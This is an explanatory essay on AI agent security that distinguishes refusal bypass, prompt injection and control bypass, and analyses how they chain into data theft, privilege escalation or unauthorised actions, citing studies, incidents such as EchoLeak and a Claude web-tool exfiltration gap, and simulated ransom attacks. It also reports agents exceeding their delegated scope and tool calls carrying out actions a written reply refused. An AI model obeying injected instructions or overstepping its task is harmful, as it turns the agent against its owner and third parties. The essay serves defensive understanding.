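# Attack chains in which bypassing an AI agent's refusals leads to theft, escalation or unauthorized actions

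## AI agents, their permissions and their refusals

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs cause actions such as reading files, sending messages or running code. Developers train the model to refuse some requests that it could carry out, such as requests for help with a burglary. Getting a model to do what it would otherwise refuse is called refusal bypass, or jailbreaking. A successful bypass of a chatbot produces text, but with an agent it may be the first step in an attack chain, a sequence in which each step supplies something the next one needs. Such a chain can end in stolen files, wider access to a company's systems or unauthorised payments.

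### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. A chatbot, by contrast, stops after answering a question. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists four components of an agent: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model; the tools, such as a calendar or a mail program; and the environment, which determines what files, websites and systems the agent can reach.

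*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An office assistant that can read its owner's mail and documents and send messages in the owner's name would run on the same pattern. If the owner asks it to go through the new mail and tell the team if a meeting has moved, the harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the owner's request. This text becomes a series of tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then outputs either a reply for the owner or a tool call, a structured request such as "open the inbox". The harness carries out the call, appends the result (here, the text of the new emails) to the prompt, and runs the model again. The next output might be a call to open an attached timetable, and the one after that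 a call to send the team a message. The loop ends when the model produces a reply and no further tool call. One request can set off hundreds of calls, and the record of earlier turns goes back into the prompt each time the owner writes again.

The model only outputs text, and other software acts on the mailbox based on that text. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* places the harm at the same point, where a model's outputs reach tools and services that change something in the world. Developers can put a safeguard between a tool call and its execution.

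To open the mailbox, the harness needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to the mail service on whose behalf the request is made. Credentials are one kind of secret, meaning information that an attacker could use to do damage, and an agent may find other secrets in the documents it reads. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes or files kept between sessions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that if an attacker gets instructions into this memory, the agent loads them again every time it starts.

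### Instructions and data in one stream

By the second pass through the loop, the assistant's prompt contains text from the developer, the owner and everyone who wrote to the owner that morning. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. The role indicates how much weight the content should have but does not isolate it from the rest of the prompt.

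*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may have no cure like the one for SQL injection, a similar-looking attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed SQL injection with queries that reserve a fixed place for data, which the database engine never treats as a command. A language model has no separate categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. In the essay's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

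The candidate's trick is a prompt injection, which means placing instructions where a model will read them. An injection is direct if the attacker is the user and types the instructions in, and indirect if the instructions are in content the agent fetches, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, point out that one poisoned resource can reach every user whose application retrieves it, without further work by the attacker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for instructions from a third party, which excludes direct injection.

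The same email can be data or a request, depending on the user's task, so labelling every email as data would not be enough. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes an assistant under orders not to share project details outside the company. An outsider emails to ask when the next product will come out. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the assistant only has to report the email, but if the user wants it to answer the inbox, the email is a request that conflicts with the standing order. Developers therefore train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources so that models follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict.

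How well the ranking holds depends on the model and the circumstances. In one small test, Kariyappa and Suh told the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and later asked it for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. Even so, when asked only whether the instructions conflicted, it was right almost every time. Breaking an invented language rule is very different from theft, and in their tests of safety conflicts Gemma stayed highly compliant however long the conversation was. Still, an agent that reads a long inbox similarly puts more text between its rules and its next action.

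Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to treat instructions inside emails, documents and tool results as information, not as commands. Training a model to behave this way does not guarantee that it will, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two reasons that apply to any developer. No training process can cover every situation that arises in real use, and a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

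### Three kinds of safeguard

Suppose one of the morning's emails comes from a stranger and contains hidden text telling the assistant to send the owner's salary letter to an outside address. The model may refuse. A safety filter separate from the model may catch the incoming email or the outgoing message. Or the mail service may reject the message because the assistant's account lacks permission to write to outsiders.

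Refusals stop many attacks in practice. Most attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make the assistant pass private information to a third party, and according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of those it knows of fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. But training only makes refusal likely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a shift in the model's outputs towards refusal that does little against inputs unlike those seen in training.

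Even if a single attack rarely works, the chance of success grows when an attacker can try repeatedly. On a benchmark of prompt injections, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker, who changes approach in response to the defence. The higher rate is not surprising, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would have about a 10% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

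Safety filters are often models themselves, usually small ones. Microsoft (2025) describes its Prompt Shields as a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages; when it flags an input, the application has to block the input or take some other protective step. Because a filter is separate from the main model, it can catch an attack that the main model would have obeyed, but it also has its own blind spots. OpenAI finds that filters on incoming text don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because these read like ordinary business correspondence and detecting them amounts to detecting a lie without the context. Filters on actions do better, but they still make mistakes. Anthropic reports that the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code, its programming agent, stops about 83% of actions that overstep the agent's task and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless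 commands. Those figures are for an overeager agent, so they are weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against a determined attacker.

Unlike a refusal, a permission is enforced by the operating system or the service, which checks the requested action against a rule regardless of the wording of the email that prompted it. Microsoft calls refusals and classifiers probabilistic defences, which lower the likelihood of an attack but may miss some instances. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model produces. The deterministic controls listed in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) include narrow tool permissions, lists of approved network destinations, read-only access by default, limits on transactions, and sandboxes, where code can run without reaching the rest of the machine. The survey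 recommends these controls wherever a rule outside the model can express the wanted property, with probabilistic controls to reduce the remaining risk.

An enforced rule protects only against the actions it covers. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies to the built-in command-line tool, while tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic recounts that outside researchers reported a subtler gap in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent. Its list of approved destinations had to include Anthropic's own service, but the rule did not check which account received the traffic, so files could be sent to an attacker's account on that service.

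An agent's permissions can also be broader than its task requires. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies multi-agent systems and distinguishes what an agent's account can technically reach from what its task has delegated to it. In 40 runs each, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek and GLM-5 used access they had to go outside their delegated scope 27, 24 and 3 times. A fixed monitor that refused every undelegated action reduced all three counts to zero, as did a smaller model acting as judge. The paper rightly treats the monitor's zero as a sanity check, since the monitor refuses exactly the actions being counted. The judge's zero is an empirical result, and a longer trial might have found a miss.

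Another safeguard is the approval prompt, which pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or block an action. In Outlook, Microsoft's Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft's guidance for developers calls this check the last line of defence. Only the pause is deterministic, because the answer depends on the user. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved about 93% of the prompts they saw, and paid less attention to each as the number grew.

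### What each safeguard stops in the office assistant

The assistant's account can be limited to emailing colleagues and reading the shared drive. The stranger's email then fails even if the model follows its instructions, because the mail service will not deliver the salary letter outside the company. An injected instruction to delete a project folder also fails, because the account has read-only access to the drive.

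If the hidden instruction is to send the letter to a colleague whose mailbox the attacker already controls, the assistant's permissions allow it, because sending documents to colleagues is part of its job. Only a refusal, a filter that detects the mismatch with the owner's request, or an owner who reads the approval prompt carefully can stop the message. If the hidden instruction is only to leave one email out of the assistant's summary, there is no action for a permission to block or the owner to approve.

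Brodt and colleagues also note that an attacker may have no refusal to bypass, because injected instructions can ask for something the model would ordinarily do. They treat refusal as a "privilege boundary", a term from computer security whose use here is disputed.

### Why a failed refusal costs more in an agent

When a chatbot that only writes text fails to refuse, someone still has to act on the text. In the office assistant, the harness acts on it immediately. The message goes out from the owner's real account and, as Microsoft observes of such assistants, passes the usual checks for forged senders, so a colleague has good reason to trust a dangerous link in it. The attack may also leave little evidence. Anthropic notes that when an injection steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call.

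How much an attacker can steal or damage depends on the tools the agent can use. David C suggests that designers assume an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call and will do the worst possible with them. With the office assistant's tools, an attacker could reach the whole mailbox and the shared documents, and act in the owner's name. Least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its task needs, reduces the damage an attacker could do.

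Refusals also appear to be less dependable once a model has tools. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* found that models which refused harmful requests as chatbots often carried them out as browser agents. Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models to see whether training that suppresses harmful text also suppresses harmful actions. In some cases, TechInformed reported, a model declined a request in its written reply while its tool calls carried out the forbidden action, so a developer who checked only the reply would have recorded a refusal.

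### Agents turned against their owners, and agents used against others

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents into misuse by the user, model misbehaviour that nobody asked for, and attacks from outside. The documented cases that involve an attacker are of two kinds.

In one kind of attack, an outsider turns an agent against its owner, as the stranger tries to do with the salary letter. An agent that acts for an attacker against its owner or user is compromised. Attackers usually compromise agents through indirect injection. The owner has every reason to help prevent this, and can narrow the agent's permissions, keep credentials out of its reach and reject suspicious approval prompts.

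The person who operates an agent can also use it to attack someone else. For example, an assistant's owner might tell it to write to another firm's customers and trick them out of their passwords. The attacker then controls the agent's permissions and answers its approval prompts. The remaining protections are the model's refusal, any filtering and monitoring that the model's provider runs on its own servers, and the victims' own security. A refusal therefore matters more here than when an outsider attacks the owner. If the operator runs a downloaded model on a private machine, the provider's filtering and monitoring are also absent.

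In an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. Because the instructions came from the legitimate user, the model and its filters had nothing unusual to detect, even though that user was the victim. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

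## Refusal bypass, prompt injection and the bypass of other controls

A hostile email can reach the office assistant and do no harm, or it can get the assistant to send documents to a stranger without the model ever refusing anything. Writers on AI security often use one term for different failures. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, complained that people kept using the term to mean jailbreaking. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the US non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers any way of overriding a model's safety behaviour or its guardrails, so it puts the model's refusals and the filters around it under one name. These failures need separate names because they have different remedies. A developer retrains a model that refuses too little, but can repair a filter or a network rule without changing the model.

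### What each term covers

The term "refusal bypass" applies wherever the attacker's words come from, and "prompt injection" applies whether or not the model would have refused the instructions. A "control bypass" gets past a safeguard other than the refusal, such as a filter, an approval prompt or a network restriction.

Refusal bypass and injection overlap, but neither contains the other. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, attribute this to how people define the two. A jailbreak is defined by its goal and target, which is content that the model's safety training makes it refuse, while an injection is defined by its method, which is to override an application's or user's instructions with the attacker's text. For example, someone who gets a translation tool to write computer code breaks the application's rules without bypassing any safety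 training. In their account of the instruction hierarchy, a jailbreak attacks the trainer's safety rules at the top, while an injection lets low-ranking text override the developer's or user's instructions.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) separates direct injection from jailbreaking by the task requested. Revealing a company's pricing method may be proper during an internal audit, so a user who extracts it against the developer's orders carries out a direct injection. Help with a biological weapon is improper in every context, so getting it takes a jailbreak. An agent that resists every jailbreak may therefore still be open to direct injection. This distinction fits theft by an agent poorly. An agent may properly send out a salary letter at its owner's request but not at a stranger's, and a well-trained model refuses only the stranger. Getting past that refusal is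 a refusal bypass, even though the task is sometimes permissible.

### Four test cases

If a user persuades a chatbot to write instructions for a burglary, that is a refusal bypass, because the model has done something it would normally refuse to do. There is no compromised agent, because the chatbot has no tools and did what its user wanted. It is a direct injection in the broad sense, because the user typed the prompt, but Damianakis and Psounis would call it one only if the chatbot had standing instructions to override.

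Suppose a document on the shared drive contains a hidden instruction to forward the week's project timetable to an outside address. Forwarding timetables is part of the assistant's job, so the model follows the instruction. The assistant is then acting for an attacker who did not have to bypass a refusal.

If the model would normally refuse to send the salary letter, but the wording of the stranger's email gets past that refusal, the attacker has both bypassed a refusal and compromised the agent. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) observes that injection and jailbreaking often compound in this way.

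An attacker can also bypass a control and gain nothing else, for example when a filter misses a hostile email but the model does not follow the instruction in it.

| Situation | Prompt injection | Refusal bypass | Control bypass | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a chatbot into burglary instructions | Direct | Yes | No | No |
| A shared document gets the assistant to forward a timetable | Indirect | No | No | Yes |
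| An email gets the assistant to send out the salary letter | Indirect | Yes | No | Yes |
| A filter misses a hostile email, and the model ignores it | Indirect | No | Yes | No |

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tests something close to the timetable case, using 4,200 pairs of work emails written to differ in a single clause. One version claimed that the email assistant already had authority to reply, and the other made a neutral request. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to any of them. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it. The claim therefore added little, since the model treated a request in an email as something to act on about half the time either way. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training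 against injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. The paper suggests that this training may have taught the model to ignore the typical wording of injections rather than to respect the limits of the user's request.

A filter can miss the hostile content in these same emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran them through two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter and measured how often each version rated an email with the false claim as more suspicious than a neutral one. The versions scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Low scores are unsurprising because the filter reads only the email, and whether the claim is true depends on what the user has authorised.

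Hostile content may reach the model and still fail. When the researchers gave Llama and SecAlign about 4,300 hostile emails from a public contest, neither model sent anything. The researchers had also told both models to report suspicious content. Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign 54.6%, so an owner relying on SecAlign would often not have learned of the attempt.

### A refusal as a privilege boundary

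Brodt and colleagues treat injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one attack. In their seven-stage framework, injection gives the attacker initial access and ends once the attacker's text is in the model's context. If the model would refuse the instructions in that text, the attacker also needs a jailbreak, a stage Brodt and colleagues call privilege escalation. In a Lawfare article, they compare it to moving from a standard user account to an administrator's.

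They acknowledge that a model has no accounts of this kind. By privilege they mean the model's willingness to use abilities that its training or the application's instructions lead it to withhold. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A party's privileges are whatever that party can get a system to do, and a privilege boundary separates these from the other things the system is able to do.
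2. A model is able to do many things that it refuses to do.
3. An attacker whose text has reached the context can therefore get only what the model does not refuse.
4. A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would have refused.
5. A jailbreak therefore takes the attacker across a privilege boundary, which is privilege escalation.

Models refuse things they are able to do, and jailbreaks change that. The definition at the start is open to dispute, because in ordinary computer security a privilege is a permission that the system records and enforces, and no system records or enforces a model's willingness.

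In the timetable case the attacker never meets the boundary, and Brodt and colleagues concede that access alone may be enough in such cases. They also write that a successful jailbreak is the key to the later stages, which is hard to reconcile with that concession. Their table of 36 incidents and studies fits the concession better. Three of them have no entry under privilege escalation, and one third of them have the entry "control bypass", which need not involve a refusal.

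A more basic objection is that the jailbreak is not an escalation, because no account has gained a permission. The mail service checks the assistant's credentials, not the model's reasons for sending a message, so it would have accepted the salary letter from the assistant's account even before the jailbreak.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gave its name to attacks in which a program misuses permissions it already holds. It tells a slightly altered true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, and its compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing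 file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to that file because it had permission, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had authority from the company to write statistics and authority from the user to write debugging output, but no way to express which one it meant to use. The company first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program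 to be free of confused deputy attacks.

An assistant that forwards the timetable is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. It uses its owner's authority to carry out a stranger's request, just as the compiler used the company's authority on a file the user had named. The compiler had no refusal to bypass, and an agent can likewise be compromised without a jailbreak.

The Tymshare case also weakens the objection, because the operating system granted nobody a new permission and a user still destroyed a file that the user had no right to change. A list of an account's permissions doesn't show what an outsider can get the account to do. The stranger could get a timetable from the assistant before the jailbreak and could get the salary letter as well afterwards, which is a real gain for the attacker.

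### What a refusal protects when nothing else does

How much a model's refusals matter depends on what checks its tool calls afterwards. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checked by default whether a specific call, with its argument values, was authorised.

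Mellafe Zuvic then built a mock merchant system with a tool for changing the account that receives payouts, and fed it a fixed model output that named an attacker's account. LangChain's standard code made the change. A separate check against a list of approved accounts denied the same call. The list must come from a source the model cannot write to, because an injection that can corrupt the call could otherwise corrupt the list too.

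If a developer keeps the default, whether the payment goes to the attacker depends on the model's behaviour. In sandboxed tests, twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in an average of 60.3% of trials, and fifteen flagship models in 18.9%. These were attempts, not thefts, and individual models varied widely within both groups. Still, an attacker would gain much more from some models than from others on the same tasks, because the models themselves behave differently.

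Brodt and colleagues are therefore right that a refusal can limit what an attacker gets, but it is not the same kind of boundary as a permission. Retraining a model only makes a refusal more likely, so a developer cannot confirm that the model will refuse in the way an administrator can confirm that a permission has been withdrawn. Security staff who look for changed permissions after a jailbreak will also find none. It is clearer to call the jailbreak a refusal bypass and to keep "privilege escalation" for cases where the attacker or the agent gains a permission, for example when a compromised assistant finds an administrator's password in a document and uses it.

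The confused deputy problem does not cover every refusal bypass. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that in direct injection and jailbreaking the instructions come from an authenticated user, while in indirect injection they come from someone with no right to instruct the agent. A person who runs an agent to attack others is its rightful user, so getting past a refusal gives that person the model's labour and skill without tricking the agent into serving someone else.

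### Alignment bypass and capability abuse

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, builds this distinction into a scheme for recording attacks. McHugh, who works at the security company Preamble, complains that analysts describe a software exploit by its parts but usually describe an injection by quoting it. The scheme, published in August 2026, has seven components. Five belong to the hostile text:

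- the carrier, which is the innocent-looking content around the instruction
- concealment from people, filters or the model's safety training
- the context-break, which makes the text after it look like a new instruction
- privilege escalation
- the payload, which states what the attacker wants

The other two components are the route by which the text reaches the model and the channel by which results return to the attacker.

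An analyst can list alignment bypass, capability abuse, both or neither under privilege escalation. Alignment bypass defeats the model's refusal training or the limits in its standing instructions. Capability abuse steers the agent into using permissions it already has, and requires no refusal bypass. McHugh treats both as optional in attacks that reach agents through outside content. Only the delivery route, the carrier, the payload and the return channel are usually necessary.

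The test cases fit this scheme well. The burglary instructions involve alignment bypass, the timetable involves capability abuse, and the salary letter involves both. An email that gets past a filter by disguising its contents would be classed as concealment. McHugh's published examples include EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It falls mainly under capability abuse because Copilot already had access to the data it leaked.

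One weakness of the scheme is that it classes capability abuse as "privilege escalation", although by definition the agent gains no permission. But McHugh does make analysts specify which of the two they mean. There is also no test of whether different analysts would label the same attack the same way, and McHugh expects them to disagree about where one objective ends and the next begins.

### Whether a complete fix is possible

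Hardy's confused deputy could be fixed, but David C argues in the essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a language model can't be, and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The fix for SQL injection works because it enforces a distinction between commands and data that the database engine already makes. Some processors do something similar by tagging memory according to its purpose. A language model makes no such distinction, so training it to prefer instructions over data, marking which text is data, and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add one from outside.

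Hardy's remedy depends on the same kind of separation. With capabilities, the compiler could specify whose authority it was using each time it opened a file. But when a model has read the owner's request and a stranger's email, it generates its tool call from both, and the call does not show which one prompted it.

Blocking known attack phrases does not help much, because an attacker can always reword them. Damianakis and Psounis note that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, and effective attacks follow a fairly small number of patterns, but no list could cover all the wordings of even one pattern.

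David C concludes that organisations should treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and should distrust any product sold as a way to stop it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. The essay mainly recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. It also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. David C fears that AI applications will cause a similar wave of breaches that no fix will end.

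This argument concerns current models and is not a proof, and the essay says only that there is "a good chance" that no full remedy will come. Research so far is consistent with this view. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent failures and defences, finds partial reductions in risk but no general solution, although the studies it compares use different agents, attacks and measures of success.

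Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that even a perfect separation of data from instructions would not fully prevent prompt injection. Their example is an email asking for a travel refund that says the head of department has approved it. The agent must judge whether the approval is real, and separating data from instructions doesn't help with that. If the agent ignores all such statements, it will reject genuine approvals, but if it believes them, it will accept forged ones. They conclude, in what they call an informal argument, that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument assumes that the agent cannot check the claim. If it can look up the approval in the department's own records, it doesn't have to rely on the email. But many everyday requests have no such record, and the dilemma remains for those.

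A guarantee becomes possible if the agent's freedom to act is limited. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a result for a strict version of this idea, in which the agent fixes a plan from the user's request before reading anything untrusted and a monitor checks every tool call.

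Dongol compares such an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn no more about the user's secrets from it than from the twin. If an assistant's task is to send its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that extracts a password reset code counts as a leak, but one that extracts the calendar does not, because an honest request would also have obtained it.

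The main theorem covers a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. Every plan is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the agent's outgoing messages but not their timing. This guarantee requires that each injection triggers a single call and that the points at which the model obeys do not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. A computer has checked the proof. The timing of the withdrawal is critical because an injected call can go out if the agent reads the email before losing its sending tool. That call could leak private information already in the agent's memory, even if the agent has not yet opened the document it needs for the task.

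This rule prevents an assistant from answering an email after reading it. The theorem covers only leaks, not injections that do other harm, such as deleting a folder. It also does not apply to agents in which the model chooses each call as it goes, such as the office assistant and Codex, because they have no fixed plan from which to construct the twin.

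## What makes separate weaknesses one attack chain

Suppose the office assistant's filter misses some hostile emails, its model sometimes follows instructions it should refuse, and its account can send email to any address. An audit would list these as three separate weaknesses, but an attacker can combine them to steal documents only if each one can be used to reach the next.

### Dependence between steps

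In an attack chain, each step supplies something the next step needs, usually access, information or authority. Suppose a stranger's email enters the prompt of a company's AI assistant, which gives the stranger access to the model. If the email gets the assistant to search the company's shared drive and the assistant finds the password for a supplier's ordering system, that step supplies information. Logging in with the password then supplies the authority to place orders.

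An earlier bypass is part of a chain only if a later step depends on it. If the same email also contains an insult that gets past a profanity filter, the attacker has bypassed a control before the theft, but no later step depends on that bypass.

MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, which accompanies a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, similarly defines a chain as a sequence in which one weakness directly creates the conditions another needs. In its example, a program miscalculates how much memory to reserve and then writes past the end of that memory. The glossary distinguishes a chain from a composite, in which several weaknesses must exist at the same time and removing any one eliminates or sharply reduces the risk.

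Engineers map such dependencies in ordinary networks with attack graphs. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) gives each exploit preconditions, which must hold before an attacker can use it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Two exploits link up when a postcondition of one is a precondition of the other. In the paper's example, an attacker at a workstation has three possible routes to full control of a company's database server. Two go through a file server and one goes directly to the database server. All three end by exploiting the same flaw, which turns ordinary access to the database server into full privileges. Repairing that flaw would block all three routes to full control, whereas a firewall rule that protected the file server would leave the direct route open.

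Tools that draw these graphs for large networks usually assume that an attacker keeps everything gained in earlier steps, which keeps the calculation manageable. That assumption suits agents less well, because the text in a prompt disappears when the session ends, and a model that followed an instruction once may refuse it the next time. Brodt and colleagues note that the attacker has to inject the instructions again for every interaction unless they are saved in a memory or a stored document.

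### The counterfactual test

When an incident includes both a bypass and a theft, the bypass may not have contributed to the theft. The test is whether the theft would still have happened if the bypass had failed and everything else had stayed the same.

A bypass is necessary if the harm would not have followed without it, as when the model would otherwise have refused to send the salary letter. A bypass that made no difference is irrelevant. For example, an email might contain an elaborate jailbreak but ask only for the project timetable, which the assistant would have forwarded anyway.

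Other bypasses are helpful, meaning that they made the harm more likely, larger or harder to notice, but it could have happened without them. For example, an attacker who has already obtained one salary letter might also get past a check on what the assistant saves to its memory, so that the assistant sends the next letter too. Similarly, in what the CWE glossary calls composites, a flaw that is not essential can still let an attacker reach more files.

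Which steps a chain needs depends on the harm. Planting instructions in the agent's memory helps with a single theft but isn't necessary, whereas Brodt and colleagues consider this kind of lasting foothold a requirement for controlling an agent remotely over time.

The test can also mislead if the attacker has another route. In Singhal and Ou's network, an attacker who broke in through the file server could have gone straight to the database server instead, so that break-in was necessary for the route taken but not for the result. An investigator reconstructing the attack needs to know about the break-in, but fixing only the file server's weakness would not have protected the database.

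The same email may work on a language model one day and fail the next, so the test often has no yes-or-no answer and becomes a comparison of success rates with and without the bypass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's pairs of work emails allow this comparison. Llama replied only a little more often to emails that falsely claimed authority than to neutral ones, so the claim helped slightly at most. The log of a real incident shows only what happened with the bypass, so investigators would have to rerun the attack without it, preferably many times, to learn how much the bypass contributed.

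### Three results of a chain

An attack chain can end in secret extraction, in privilege escalation, or in an unauthorised action within existing permissions.

In secret extraction, the attacker obtains a password or other secret. For example, a hidden instruction gets the office assistant to find the supplier's password and email it to the attacker. The extraction is complete only when the attacker receives the password, but an approval prompt on outgoing email is not enough to prevent it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that the agent has still read the sensitive data and may disclose it through another permitted path.

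MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* defines escalation as gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network. Administrator permissions count, but so can those of an account with access to one particular system or function. For example, a hidden instruction might get the assistant to ask the IT department, in its owner's name, for access to the payroll folder. If the IT department agrees, the assistant can open files it couldn't open before, and the folder's access list records the change.

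An unauthorised action within existing permissions is one the system allows but the owner has not asked for or agreed to. The assistant might accept a supplier's price rise using only its ordinary ability to send email. Hardy's compiler took such an action when it overwrote the billing records. In an OpenAI example with no attacker, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which is outside its task.

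One step in an attack can make the next possible. A stolen password may let an attacker log in with higher permissions, and those permissions may allow a payment. One injection can also produce several results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a simulated ransom attack, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The injected instructions told an agent to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and then demand money for the files' return. This attack combines secret extraction with unauthorised actions and requires no new permission.

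### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together expose an agent's user to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the model, access to private data gives the agent something to steal, and the external channel sends it to the attacker. The three capabilities form a composite in MITRE's sense, because all must be present at once, while the theft itself is a chain.

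Removing any one link in the chain prevents the theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to collect and forward the inbox's contents. If the assistant reads only email from trusted senders, the instruction never reaches the model. If it runs in a test environment with no real data, it has nothing worth sending. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, the attacker should not receive the data.

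In his running notes, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison considers the channel for sending data out the easiest to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts that channel by limiting outgoing network requests.

It can be hard to tell whether the channel for sending data out is closed, since even loading an image from a website can send data to the site's owner. In July 2026, Willison described a gap that Ayush Paul had found in Claude's tool for reading web pages. The tool could not open an address the model had made up, which blocked the obvious way of sending data out. But it could follow links on pages it had already opened, so a hostile site could learn private facts from the links the agent chose. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic fixed the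 gap by stopping the tool from following such links.

The trifecta identifies the three capabilities a theft requires, but an attack on an agent with all three may still fail. Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent, though newer models make that claim harder to defend. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code's auto mode for Anthropic. In this mode, a classifier decides whether commands may run. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package presented as a routine part of a project's tests.

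### Chains that the trifecta leaves out

Willison (2025) acknowledged in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts, that the trifecta covers only data theft. An injection that gets the office assistant to delete a folder needs neither private data nor a channel back to the attacker. The same is true of the request to a colleague for access to the payroll folder.

Meta's rule is meant to cover these cases by broadening two of the conditions. An agent should have no more than two of these in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

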